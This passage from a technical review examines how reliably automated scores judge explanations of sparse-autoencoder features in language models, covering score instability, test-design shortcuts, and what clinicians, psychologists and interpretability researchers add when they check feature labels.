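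To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The variance σ²_between measures how much scores differ between features, and σ²_within measures how much the same feature's score changes when the researchers change the pipeline. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when a feature's own scores vary as much as scores from different features.

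| ICC (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, and it remained stable when only the explainer or the wording changed. No score was reliable when the excerpts changed. Low reliability across text sources may reflect a real difference in how a feature behaves in code and in encyclopaedia articles. That does not explain low reliability across random draws, because all five samples came from the same list of strong examples.

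Differences in simulation score may have little to do with the explanation. In all five draws for one Pythia feature, the explainer described the feature as algebraic equations, in the same or nearly the same words. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that two explanations are similar therefore does not show that their scores will be similar.

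#### Comparing dictionaries and ranking features

The random draw affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the variance to the draw and less than 7 percent to the design, though an appendix table gives 50 and 2 percent. The gap was much smaller for detection on Apertus, where the draw accounts for 17 percent and the design for 15 percent, according to the appendix. The source of text accounts for far more than either.

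This makes small differences between dictionaries hard to interpret. On Apertus, one design had an average detection score of 0.70 and the other two 0.62, but the higher-scoring dictionary averaged only 0.62 in the experiment that compared explainers. In Jin and colleagues' study, four SAE designs had average scores between 0.930 and 0.931 over five training runs each, with margins of 0.005 to 0.012. With only one run of each, any of the four could have come first.

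Rankings of individual features were also unstable, so a list of the ten best-explained features from a single run depends partly on luck. The reported overlaps imply that the top-ten lists from two draws shared fewer than one feature for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Two random lists of ten from about 240 Pythia features would share 0.4 features on average. When only the wording of the explanations changed, the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features.

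The number of excerpts required for a test also affected which features received a score. Of the 264 Apertus features with at least one activating example in some collection, only 130 had ten, so requiring ten removed 51 percent of them.

#### How far the result carries

Some of this instability probably comes from small tests. Detection used ten activating excerpts and ten negatives per feature, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05. Within a single draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, or about one answer, so many features must have tied. With 200 excerpts per feature, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, this kind of error should be about two thirds smaller.

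Simulation may have had a similar problem. The published prompt has the scorer give one number per text, although the paper describes predictions for every token. If the scorer gave only one number per text, the correlation would be calculated over a few texts and would vary widely by chance.

Some of the variation also affected all features together. Average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus, an unrelated model. Chance differences between individual features would not produce nearly the same pattern in both models. Something about each draw, perhaps the positions it took from the list of strongest examples, seems to have raised or lowered every score. A shared shift reduces the ICC without changing the order of the features, but the small overlap between top-ten lists shows that the order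 changed too.

The poor result for fuzzing also calls for caution, because it may reflect a weakness in one version of the test. Fuzzing's average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance and far below the medians that Paulo and colleagues reported. Scores that hardly separate good explanations from bad ones contain little signal to reproduce.

Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer of each model, with 100 to 267 features per condition. They describe their variance estimates as approximate and do not claim that their figures apply everywhere. Their results still put the burden of proof on anyone who reports a ranking from one draw.

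They suggest repeating the scoring with several random draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap among top-ranked features is less than twice what chance predicts. Their five-draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 language model calls for about 240 features. Checking a sample this way would add little to the work of scoring a whole dictionary. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, the number of examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

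### High scores without reading the explanation

Even a stable score might not depend on the explanation, because the way a pipeline builds its test can reveal the answers. A multiple-choice exam has the same flaw if the longest option is always correct. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public test data.

The clearest case comes from fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each activating excerpt is 17 tokens long, and the pipeline usually cuts it so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. In inactive excerpts, the pipeline almost never marks the ninth token. Chen tried answering yes whenever the ninth token was marked and no otherwise. This rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating and inactive excerpts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models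 that originally scored these features.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. When he assumed random positions for the marks in the negatives, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly better than the language models. A rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969. It avoids this problem because that number can be calculated from the stored activations. Negatives had 3.6 marks on average, and activating excerpts had 1.9.

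Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}\right)$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of marks differs between activating and inactive excerpts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose every inactive excerpt has four marks, but only 10 percent of activating excerpts do. TV is then 0.9, and labelling an excerpt as activating unless it has four marks is right 95 percent of the time, averaged over the two groups. If the pipeline chose marks the same way for both groups, TV would be 0 and no rule based on counting marks could beat chance. Chen derived this remedy but has not tested it.

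The clues differ between pipelines. The current version of EleutherAI's software, which implements the Paulo pipeline, no longer centres excerpts by default, but it marks one fixed position in every negative. Checking only that position gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench does not have this weakness because it uses detection without marks. In Chen's tests, EleutherAI's software also put 10 of each feature's 50 test examples in the explainer's prompt, so the test was not fully independent.

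Simulation scoring has a different weakness. OpenAI's 2023 test data list each neuron's five most strongly activating excerpts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used it. Still, the comparison shows that a simulation score can rise substantially by separating active from inactive excerpts, without identifying the right tokens.

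#### Whether scorers take the shortcut

Language models may not use a shortcut even when one exists. Chen looked at the few excerpts where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer. Each of three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of 11 activating excerpts whose centre token had no mark, and rejected all five negatives whose centre token had one. This suggests that they were judging the text, though 16 excerpts are too few to be sure. However, the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks worked well, so they may use the count as a clue.

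The shortcut is a greater risk when researchers train a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored excerpts to predict which tokens were active. It scored 0.526 on new features when given their explanations, and a version trained without explanations scored 0.438. Most of its apparent skill therefore did not require an explanation.

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text at random places. Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, simulated activations for 49 features. The average correlation between simulated and real activations was 0.331 when Jev was given the correct explanations and 0.013 when explanations were swapped between features. The best rule based on position scored 0.015. An open eight-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same contrast, scoring 0.194 with the correct explanations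 and 0.019 with swapped ones.

These results are the most reassuring in the paper because the scores clearly depended on the explanations, even on a cleaner test. But the scores were lower than on the stored excerpts, where Jev had averaged 0.478 for the same 49 features. The score fell for 44 of them. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of inactive text, so the clue may account for only part of the fall. The features ranked in a fairly similar order in both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen found no proof that the clue changes rankings but notes that the test might have missed a partial change.

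A score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the explanation would score on the same excerpts. Chen recommends reporting this baseline beside every score. Swapping explanations between features is another check that takes little effort, and Paulo and colleagues' test passed it.

### Features of untrained networks

Good automatic scores do not confirm that features reflect what a network has learned. In their 2026 paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that SAEs also received good scores when trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models.)

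An explanation can be accurate and score well even when the network is random. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE could find a direction that is active on "Thailand", and "the word 'Thailand'" would be an accurate explanation. The score would be evidence that the explanation predicts the activations, but not that training had given the network a concept of Thailand.

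Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also question whether SAEs beat random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Van der Ben and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that SAEs with good reconstruction and sparsity can detect only a small subset of the true features. A high average explanation score would not reveal the missed features either, because it covers only the features that the SAE found.

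Defenders of SAEs can point to tests of what features do. Features from a trained SAE outscored those from a random one in Paulo and colleagues' intervention test, which can detect differences that a test of activating text misses. This only partly answers Heap's group, who compared trained and random networks, not trained and random SAEs. Running the same pipeline on a copy of the network with random weights would be a sensible control for any study that uses explanations to show what a network has learned.

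### Scoring features without an explanation

A low score can mean that a feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer failed to describe the pattern. Some tests distinguish these cases by assessing the feature without an explanation. Chen cites Paulo and Belrose (2026), who evaluate SAE features this way.

An odd-one-out test can check a feature without a written explanation of it. A judge reads four texts that activate the feature and one that does not, in random order, and tries to find the inactive one. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. If the judge succeeds much more often than that, the activating texts have something recognisable in common, whether or not anyone has put it into words. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity measure also works without a written explanation.

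These tests are better for comparing dictionaries because they remove the explainer as a source of variation. Their results still depend on the choice of excerpts. If the inactive text in an odd-one-out test is about an unrelated subject, a judge can find it without noticing exactly what the feature responds to. These tests also cannot replace detection for someone who wants to use a catalogue, because they do not test the descriptions that person will read.

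### What a high score establishes

A high detection score is evidence that the explanation helps a scorer tell whether the feature is on in texts like those in the test. The evidence is stronger if the score holds up across several random samples and falls to chance when explanations are swapped between features. That is enough to shortlist features or to reject explanations that plainly do not fit. For example, if the explanation "chest infection" scores 0.95 against random web text, it has passed a test of whether the feature concerns that general subject. But a feature that responds only to pneumonia, or one that also responds to infections a doctor has ruled out, could get the same score unless the test includes texts that distinguish these cases and the scorer can judge them.

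## Why checking an explanation can require a domain expert

People who check an explanation can ask whether it predicts when the feature is active, or whether it is correct about the subject. A careful reader without special training can often judge prediction by comparing the explanation with new excerpts. On everyday text, ordinary readers and a good scorer gave nearly the same answers. Correctness is harder to judge because several explanations can fit the same excerpts. The reader has to know the alternatives and whether the data are enough to distinguish them. This often takes a domain expert, someone trained in the subject the features are about, such as a clinician or a psychologist.

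An explanation can predict well and still be wrong. For example, a feature might be active on blood test results that show high urea, and the explainer might write "kidney failure". Kidney failure raises urea, but so does dehydration. If most of the high-urea patients in the evaluation data have failing kidneys, the explanation will get a good detection score. A doctor would still reject it, because the feature responds to high urea whatever the cause.

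### Predicting activity in medical texts

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) asked medical experts only about prediction. They trained SAEs on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to represent the meaning of queries and documents. The dictionary they examined most closely has 3,072 features, of which at most 64 are active on any one text. For each feature they selected, they gave a small medical language model the five passages and five queries that activated the feature most strongly, along with two passages that did not activate it. The model then wrote a topic label, a short description and some keywords.

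A reader without medical training could find fault with some of these labels. One feature is labeled "pandemic impact", but it is active on the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" The label is probably too narrow, since the query has nothing to do with a pandemic.

Other predictions depend on knowing the vocabulary. The passage that best answers this query calls kidney stones "urolithiasis". A reader who did not know the word would have only the phrase "stone episodes" to suggest that the "kidney stones" feature should be active.

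Medical knowledge can also lead to a wrong prediction. Another passage recommends testing blood fats and liver function every three months for patients taking retinoids, drugs related to vitamin A. A doctor would recognise this as laboratory monitoring and might expect the features "laboratory" and "surveillance" to be active, but both are off. The passage does not contain the word "laboratory" or "monitoring", so a reader who only looked for matching words would do better than the doctor.

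Bouchacourt and Brison gave five medical experts descriptions of 30 features, each paired with one passage. Half of the passages activated the feature described and half did not. The experts rated how likely each passage was to activate its feature, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Their average rating was correct for 27 of the 30 passages. The other three passages did activate the feature, but the average rating indicated that they did not.

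The figure of 27 describes the group's accuracy, not each expert's, because averaging cancels out some individual mistakes. With only 30 passages, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent.

A larger problem is that the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, which is 2 percent of the dictionary. A language model produced those scores by doing almost the same task that the experts later did, so the selection had already removed most of the explanations that would have failed.

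The language model's predictions were much weaker across the wider set of features. Their average correlation with actual activity was 0.44 on the training collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other medical collections. The experts' averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.81, but the experts judged only features on which the model had already done well, so the higher figure does not show that they predict better than the model. A random sample from the whole dictionary would have allowed a fair comparison.

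The experts also could not correct a description. They only applied it to a passage, so a useful but medically wrong description, such as "kidney failure" for the urea feature, could have passed.

### Psychologists and personality features

Comparing a language model with psychologists shows more clearly what a model can miss. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control the personality an eight-billion-parameter language model displays in its answers. They used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

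The researchers generated 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one gives the reaction of a person who scores high on the trait and the other that of a person who scores low. Features that were active much more often on either the high-scoring or the low-scoring sentences became candidates. The researchers then amplified and suppressed each candidate while the model answered open-ended questions, such as how it would behave at a gathering where new relationships could develop. A candidate passed if the answers stayed coherent and clearly moved towards one end of the trait.

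The judges in this study assessed the model's answers rather than written explanations. However, they had to decide whether a trait's name correctly described what a feature does, which is the same kind of decision that checking an explanation requires.

Some explanations are easy to check. The model wrote that it would behave in a kind and respectful way when one extraversion feature was suppressed, and that it would be "full of energy and enthusiasm" when the same feature was amplified. Another candidate feature, for conscientiousness, was active on 88 percent of the high-scoring reactions and only 10 percent of the low-scoring ones, but amplifying it hardly changed the answers.

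An openness feature is harder to judge. The model wrote about activities such as attending exhibitions when Zhang and colleagues suppressed the feature, and about immersing itself in the beauty of art and music when they amplified it. They consider this a subtle but consistent increase in openness. To judge that claim, a reader has to know how psychologists define the trait and whether warmer language about art is enough to count.

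Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and three psychologists each judged all 723 candidates. The psychologists worked independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table below is based on the published totals.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

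The model accepted 286 candidate features, about twice as many as the 138 the psychologists accepted. They agreed on 103, so measured against the psychologists' choices, the model had a recall of 75 percent and a precision of 36 percent. A catalogue based on the model's judgement alone would have contained nearly two features that the psychologists rejected for every one they accepted. The model accepted this many even though it had been prompted to be conservative and to reject a candidate if unsure.

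The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70 percent. This sounds better than it is. Because the psychologists rejected most candidates, a program that rejected every candidate without reading anything would have agreed with them 81 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

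Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if the two sides had made the same numbers of acceptances and rejections independently of each other. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. In this case,

$$p_e = \frac{286}{723}\cdot\frac{138}{723} + \frac{437}{723}\cdot\frac{585}{723} \approx 0.565$$

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.698 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.31$$

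The program that rejected everything would have a kappa of zero.

The psychologists agreed with one another much more closely before their discussion. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, was 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 0.31 measures the model's agreement with a consensus rather than with individuals. Still, the psychologists seem to have shared a standard that the model did not apply.

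The result is good evidence that this model needed supervision, but weaker evidence that the supervisor had to be a psychologist. The comparison had no group of careful readers from outside psychology, who might also have rejected many of the model's choices. It also covered only one model and one prompt.

Experts' agreement also depends on what they have to decide. In an earlier step of the same study, three experts matched everyday situations to the narrower facets that make up each trait. They agreed most on openness, with a kappa of 0.93, and least on agreeableness, with a kappa of 0.60. When psychologists judged features, however, agreeableness had the highest agreement of any trait.

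### Clinicians and labels for intensive-care data

Clinicians had to judge the feature labels in a study of hospital records. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that predict outcomes such as death from 48 hours of intensive-care data, with up to 135 variables including blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs given. The researchers designed an SAE in which each feature depends on a few variables during certain periods of the stay. A language model then wrote a clinical label for each feature from a summary of its strongest examples.

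Clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated a sample of 30 labels from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant completely wrong, 3 meant vaguely correct but imprecise, and 5 meant accurate and clinically meaningful. For each label, the clinicians saw the same information the language model had received, which was the feature's three main variables, its association with death, and up to ten patient records.

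The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no label received a 1, so most of the labels were at least close to acceptable. But rating a finished label may be a more lenient test than asking clinicians to write their own, because a plausible suggestion can keep them from thinking of alternatives.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of raters. It mostly refers to four clinicians and lists 30 ratings from each, but in one sentence it says that 16 of the 30 labels received at least a 4 from "all three raters". Four is almost certainly correct, and the sentence may be left over from an earlier version with three raters. If so, fewer than 16 labels may have received at least a 4 from all four.

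#### Agreement on individual labels

The clinicians often disagreed about which labels were good. Yeo and colleagues measured this with quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered ratings that treats large disagreements as more serious than small ones. Its standard formula is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(5-1)^2}$$

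*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of labels that one clinician rated *i* and another rated *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement between ratings of 4 and 5 has a weight of 1/16, and one between ratings of 2 and 5 has a weight of 9/16.

Kappa for pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.11 to 0.47. Yeo and colleagues call this fair agreement, although the lowest value is close to chance. Two clinicians' ratings of the same label differed by 0.77 points on average. Based on the published totals, randomly pairing their ratings would have given an average difference of about 0.97 points, so one clinician's rating only weakly predicted another's.

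Kappa is low partly because the clinicians gave mostly 4s and 5s. When ratings vary little, even small disagreements reduce kappa considerably, and 30 labels are too few to estimate it precisely. The high averages are still good evidence about the labels as a group, but a poor basis for trusting a label that only one clinician has approved.

#### The cardiogenic shock error

Six labels received a 2 from at least one clinician. These labels often named a specific cause that the data could not establish, such as "Cardiogenic Shock".

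Shock is a dangerous state in which the organs receive too little blood. It can occur because the heart pumps too weakly (cardiogenic shock), because an infection makes the blood vessels widen (septic shock), or because of severe bleeding. In each case, the patient may have low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The variables behind this feature could not distinguish between these types of shock, so the label was more specific than the evidence allowed.

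Another label in the same dictionary avoids the problem. "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia" means the patient has high lactate and is receiving drugs to raise blood pressure. This combination is also typical of shock, but the label describes only what the record contains, without stating a cause.

An ordinary detection test would probably miss the error, because a scorer could predict the feature's activity from low blood pressure and high lactate alone. Adding patients with confirmed septic shock to the test would expose it, but the test's designer has to know that septic shock is the alternative to check.

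Clinical knowledge also helps a reader decide which of a feature's variables matter. One feature, labelled "Severe Metabolic Acidosis", combines two measures of excess acid in the blood with a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the insulin may be included because some of these patients have diabetes, not because of any direct link with the acidosis. Another feature, "Sustained Normal Temperature", includes an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but the records contain so few values for either that the feature effectively detects temperature alone.

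A label can make medical sense without describing the feature, so approval from clinicians does not replace a test of prediction. Yeo and colleagues raise this problem in another part of their study, where a language model explained predictions for individual patients. They warn that a model with extensive medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any input, so a high rating does not guarantee that the explanation reflects the network's reasoning.

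### Glyph and patients' later diagnoses

Researchers can also check clinical features against what later happens to patients. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts features from the embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, then tests whether each feature predicts diseases that doctors diagnose one to four years later.

With 4,285 features and 141 outcomes, there were 604,185 combinations to test, and many would look significant by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests:

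$$\frac{0.05}{604{,}185} \approx 8.28 \times 10^{-8}$$

At this threshold, 4,463 combinations showed a raised risk, and 397 features appeared in at least one of them. The researchers then repeated the tests on patients not used in the selection. In a separate group from the original site, 69 percent of the associations held, and at a second site 74 percent did. A third site had too few laboratory results, but 55 percent of the associations based on scans and reports held there.

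They also adjusted each association for possible confounders (other factors that could explain it), including age, sex, smoking and the ten other features most strongly associated with the outcome. At the original site, 27 percent of the associations remained.

Testing whether a feature predicts later diagnoses gives indirect evidence about its label, because doctors already know what many conditions lead to. For example, cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver, raises the risk of liver cancer. A feature that Glyph labels as cirrhosis and enlarged veins predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. An increase of one standard deviation in its activation multiplied the odds of a later diagnosis by 1.6 to 2.6. If the feature had predicted only unrelated conditions, such as broken bones, the label would have been doubtful.

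But related conditions often lead to the same diseases, so this check cannot always identify the right label. A feature labelled "enlarged spleen" also predicted liver cancer, and an enlarged spleen is common in people with cirrhosis. The association weakened when the researchers adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings. A feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations after adjustment.

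The feature with the most associations, which comes from the CT scans, has no satisfactory explanation. Holland and colleagues call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning one involving the liver and bile ducts. It predicted 96 of the 141 outcomes, and 52 of those associations remained after adjustment. Patients with the pattern had more often had their gallbladder removed, but this did not account for the raised risk. The statistics are strong evidence that the feature contains information about future disease, but they don't establish what it detects in the scan, and answering that would require help from an expert in reading scans.

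Some associations may reflect how hospitals work. Two of the laboratory features concern recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and one of them was associated with later heart failure. Holland and colleagues point out that doctors may have ordered the recordings because they already suspected heart disease. A reader who didn't know when doctors order this test could mistake the feature for an early sign of illness.

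Clinical expertise did contribute to Glyph. A radiologist specified the risk factors for one of the adjusted analyses, including diabetes, high blood pressure and statin use. For a feature associated with later sepsis, a visual review of the scans found severely swollen, fluid-filled bowel loops. But a statistical rule selected the 397 features because they predicted a later disease, so that number doesn't show how many of their labels clinicians would accept.

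### Interpretability researchers and automated explainers

One comparison seems to show that experts write worse explanations than language models. In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to explain features from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers could study activating examples on Neuronpedia, try their own prompts and amplify the features.

They competed against two automated methods. One was Delphi, EleutherAI's version of the standard pipeline. The other was an agent, a language model that could test its ideas on new texts and revise its explanation over several rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the explanations for both methods and scored the explanations from all three sources.

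In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne report scores of 58 percent for the researchers, 82 percent for the agent and 84 percent for Delphi. These scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers' is a detection score while the other two are averages of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. The full results for the 27 features allow a direct comparison.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
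|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The researchers still scored much lower on detection and fuzzing, and they had the best average for only one of the 27 features. OpenAI's 2023 study found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but it used a different score and explained neurons rather than features.

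The scorer seems to have applied careful explanations poorly. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5 percent. The researchers' explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored 59 percent. A reader who followed it should have recognised nearly all the excerpts that fit Delphi's version, because it includes "so far" too. The extra detail probably led the scorer to make mistakes, as Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest.

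The results for simple features support the same conclusion. For five of the features, a single token accounted for at least half of the total activation, so the pattern should have been easy to describe. The researchers' explanations averaged 70 percent on these, compared with 89.5 percent for Delphi. As specialists, the researchers probably noticed these patterns but described them in a way that was difficult for the scorer to use.

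Parkhamchuk and Payne add that more than 98 percent of a feature's activations are weaker than those in its top examples and look much noisier. An explanation that covers these weaker activations needs qualifications, which make it harder to turn into a yes-or-no prediction. The two researchers regard the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high any explanation can score.

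For another feature, the researchers explained its effect on the output, writing that it anticipates a next word related to applications. Their explanation scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 percent. Detection doesn't test effects on the output, so the lower score is not evidence that the researchers were wrong.

The study therefore tests expertise in how neural networks work, using a score for how well one small language model can predict activity. The features it describes concern everyday language, such as "so far" and the names of months. Its result does not conflict with those from psychology and medicine, because the experts there judged whether a description was right about their own subject.

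A pipeline that keeps whichever explanation has the highest automatic score may discard an expert's correction. For example, a clinician might change "cardiogenic shock" to "signs of shock, cause not established". This would make the label more accurate, but the added caution could lower its detection score.

#### Combining both kinds of expertise

Interpretability researchers can find many faults without special knowledge of the subject. Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's explanations of 50 features and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, three were unclear or far too long, and two were wrong. One of the wrong explanations said that a feature detects short pieces of words, but the feature is active on tokens that end in "u".

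Checking the explanation of some features requires knowledge of both neural networks and the subject. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a network that assigns standard diagnosis codes to clinical notes. For the code for an infected surgical wound, the network gave weight to the word "and". When they broke down the activations for "and", they found a feature related to wounds failing to heal. A language model's activations for a word also contain information about the surrounding text. A clinician who didn't know this would normally dismiss the weight on "and" as a mistake, since the word has no medical meaning.

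Zhang and colleagues report a similar example from psychology. Amplifying their main conscientiousness feature raised the model's score on a personality questionnaire from 0.87 to 0.90, and suppressing it lowered the score to 0.83. But in the sentences describing conscientious reactions, about 86 percent of the feature's strongest activations were on full stops, so someone who looked only at the active tokens would conclude that it detects punctuation. A psychologist can judge whether the questionnaire answers show conscientiousness, but may need an interpretability researcher to explain why a feature for a personality trait is active on full stops.

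## How much expert time checking takes and how to use less of it

An expert can check one explanation in a minute or two, but a dictionary has thousands. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a program for reviewing explanations, and timed three interpretability researchers using it on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 features.

### What it costs to check every explanation

If *r* people each check *N* explanations, spend *m* minutes on each and earn *w* dollars an hour, the cost is

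$$C = \frac{r\,N\,m\,w}{60}$$

The three researchers took 107 minutes to judge whether the explanations of 129 features were adequate, or 0.83 minutes per feature. One of the paper's authors later reviewed 233 features more carefully, with help from a language model, in about eight hours, or roughly two minutes per feature. The researchers received $70 an hour, and the table uses this rate throughout.

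| Kind of check | Minutes per feature | Hours, one rater | Cost, one rater | Cost, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment of adequacy | 0.83 | 227 | $15,900 | $47,600 |
| Careful review | 2 | 546 | $38,200 | $115,000 |

Even the quick check by one person costs about ten times as much as having GPT-4.1 write and score all the explanations. The budget covers judging the explanations but not improving them, and it leaves out training, breaks and any discussion between raters who disagree.

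Specialists would probably cost more. At $200 an hour, a careful review by one person would cost $109,000. Specialists might also need more time, because the features in this dictionary come from a general language model and the program had already arranged the evidence on one screen. A clinician who has to read several patient records to check each feature is unlikely to finish in 50 seconds.

### How DECODE spreads a few judgments over a dictionary

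DECODE reduces the work by asking people to judge a small number of features and training a classifier to label the rest. It divides the review into three stages, each with a single question.

In the first stage, the reviewer looks for concepts that the SAE has split arbitrarily between two features. The program pairs features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, and the reviewer compares their activating examples. In one pair, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, so a reviewer who read them separately would have found nothing wrong.

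In the second stage, the reviewer decides whether a feature's explanations fit its activating examples. Each feature has three explanations from different language models. The program breaks them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates how far the models agree:

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\,W_k$$

*E*ₖ is the number of models with a phrase in group *k*, and *W*ₖ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each model has a weight of 1, split equally among its phrases. Suppose two models each write one phrase about missing things, and a third writes one phrase about missing things and another about legal documents. The group about missing things has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and includes all three models, so it contributes 2.5. The phrase about legal documents contributes nothing because only one model wrote it. The score is 2.5 / 3, or about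 0.83.

In the third stage, the reviewer works out why an explanation failed. The explainer may have missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or in the context, such as a topic. If the examples have no clear pattern, the reviewer labels the feature as noisy. A new prompt might help the explainer find a pattern it missed, but fixing a noisy feature requires a better SAE.

At every stage, the program chooses which features the reviewer sees. It first shows the most representative feature from each of 20 or 30 groups. Once the classifier has learned from these, the program shows features near the boundary between two categories, where one more label is most informative. Finally, it shows features on which the classifier is confident but two other types of classifier disagree with it.

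In the second and third stages, the classifier uses 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the feature's scores, its activations and how well the explainers agree. It never uses the examples or explanations themselves. This approach relies on features with similar numbers belonging in the same category, so it fails when different faults produce the same numbers.

### How far the three researchers agreed

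Each researcher spent about two hours on the task and made between 138 and 168 judgments. Many of these concerned pairs of features or led only to a later stage, so each person gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand. That is about 0.6 percent of the dictionary. Automatic labelling supplied the other 99.4 percent, with these totals:

| Final category | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
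|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three researchers concluded that roughly half the features were well explained and that most of the others were noisy, but they differed widely on the rarer faults. One researcher's results included 17 times as many features with missed wording as another's, because the two had labelled only six and three such features by hand and the classifier had extended those labels to the whole dictionary.

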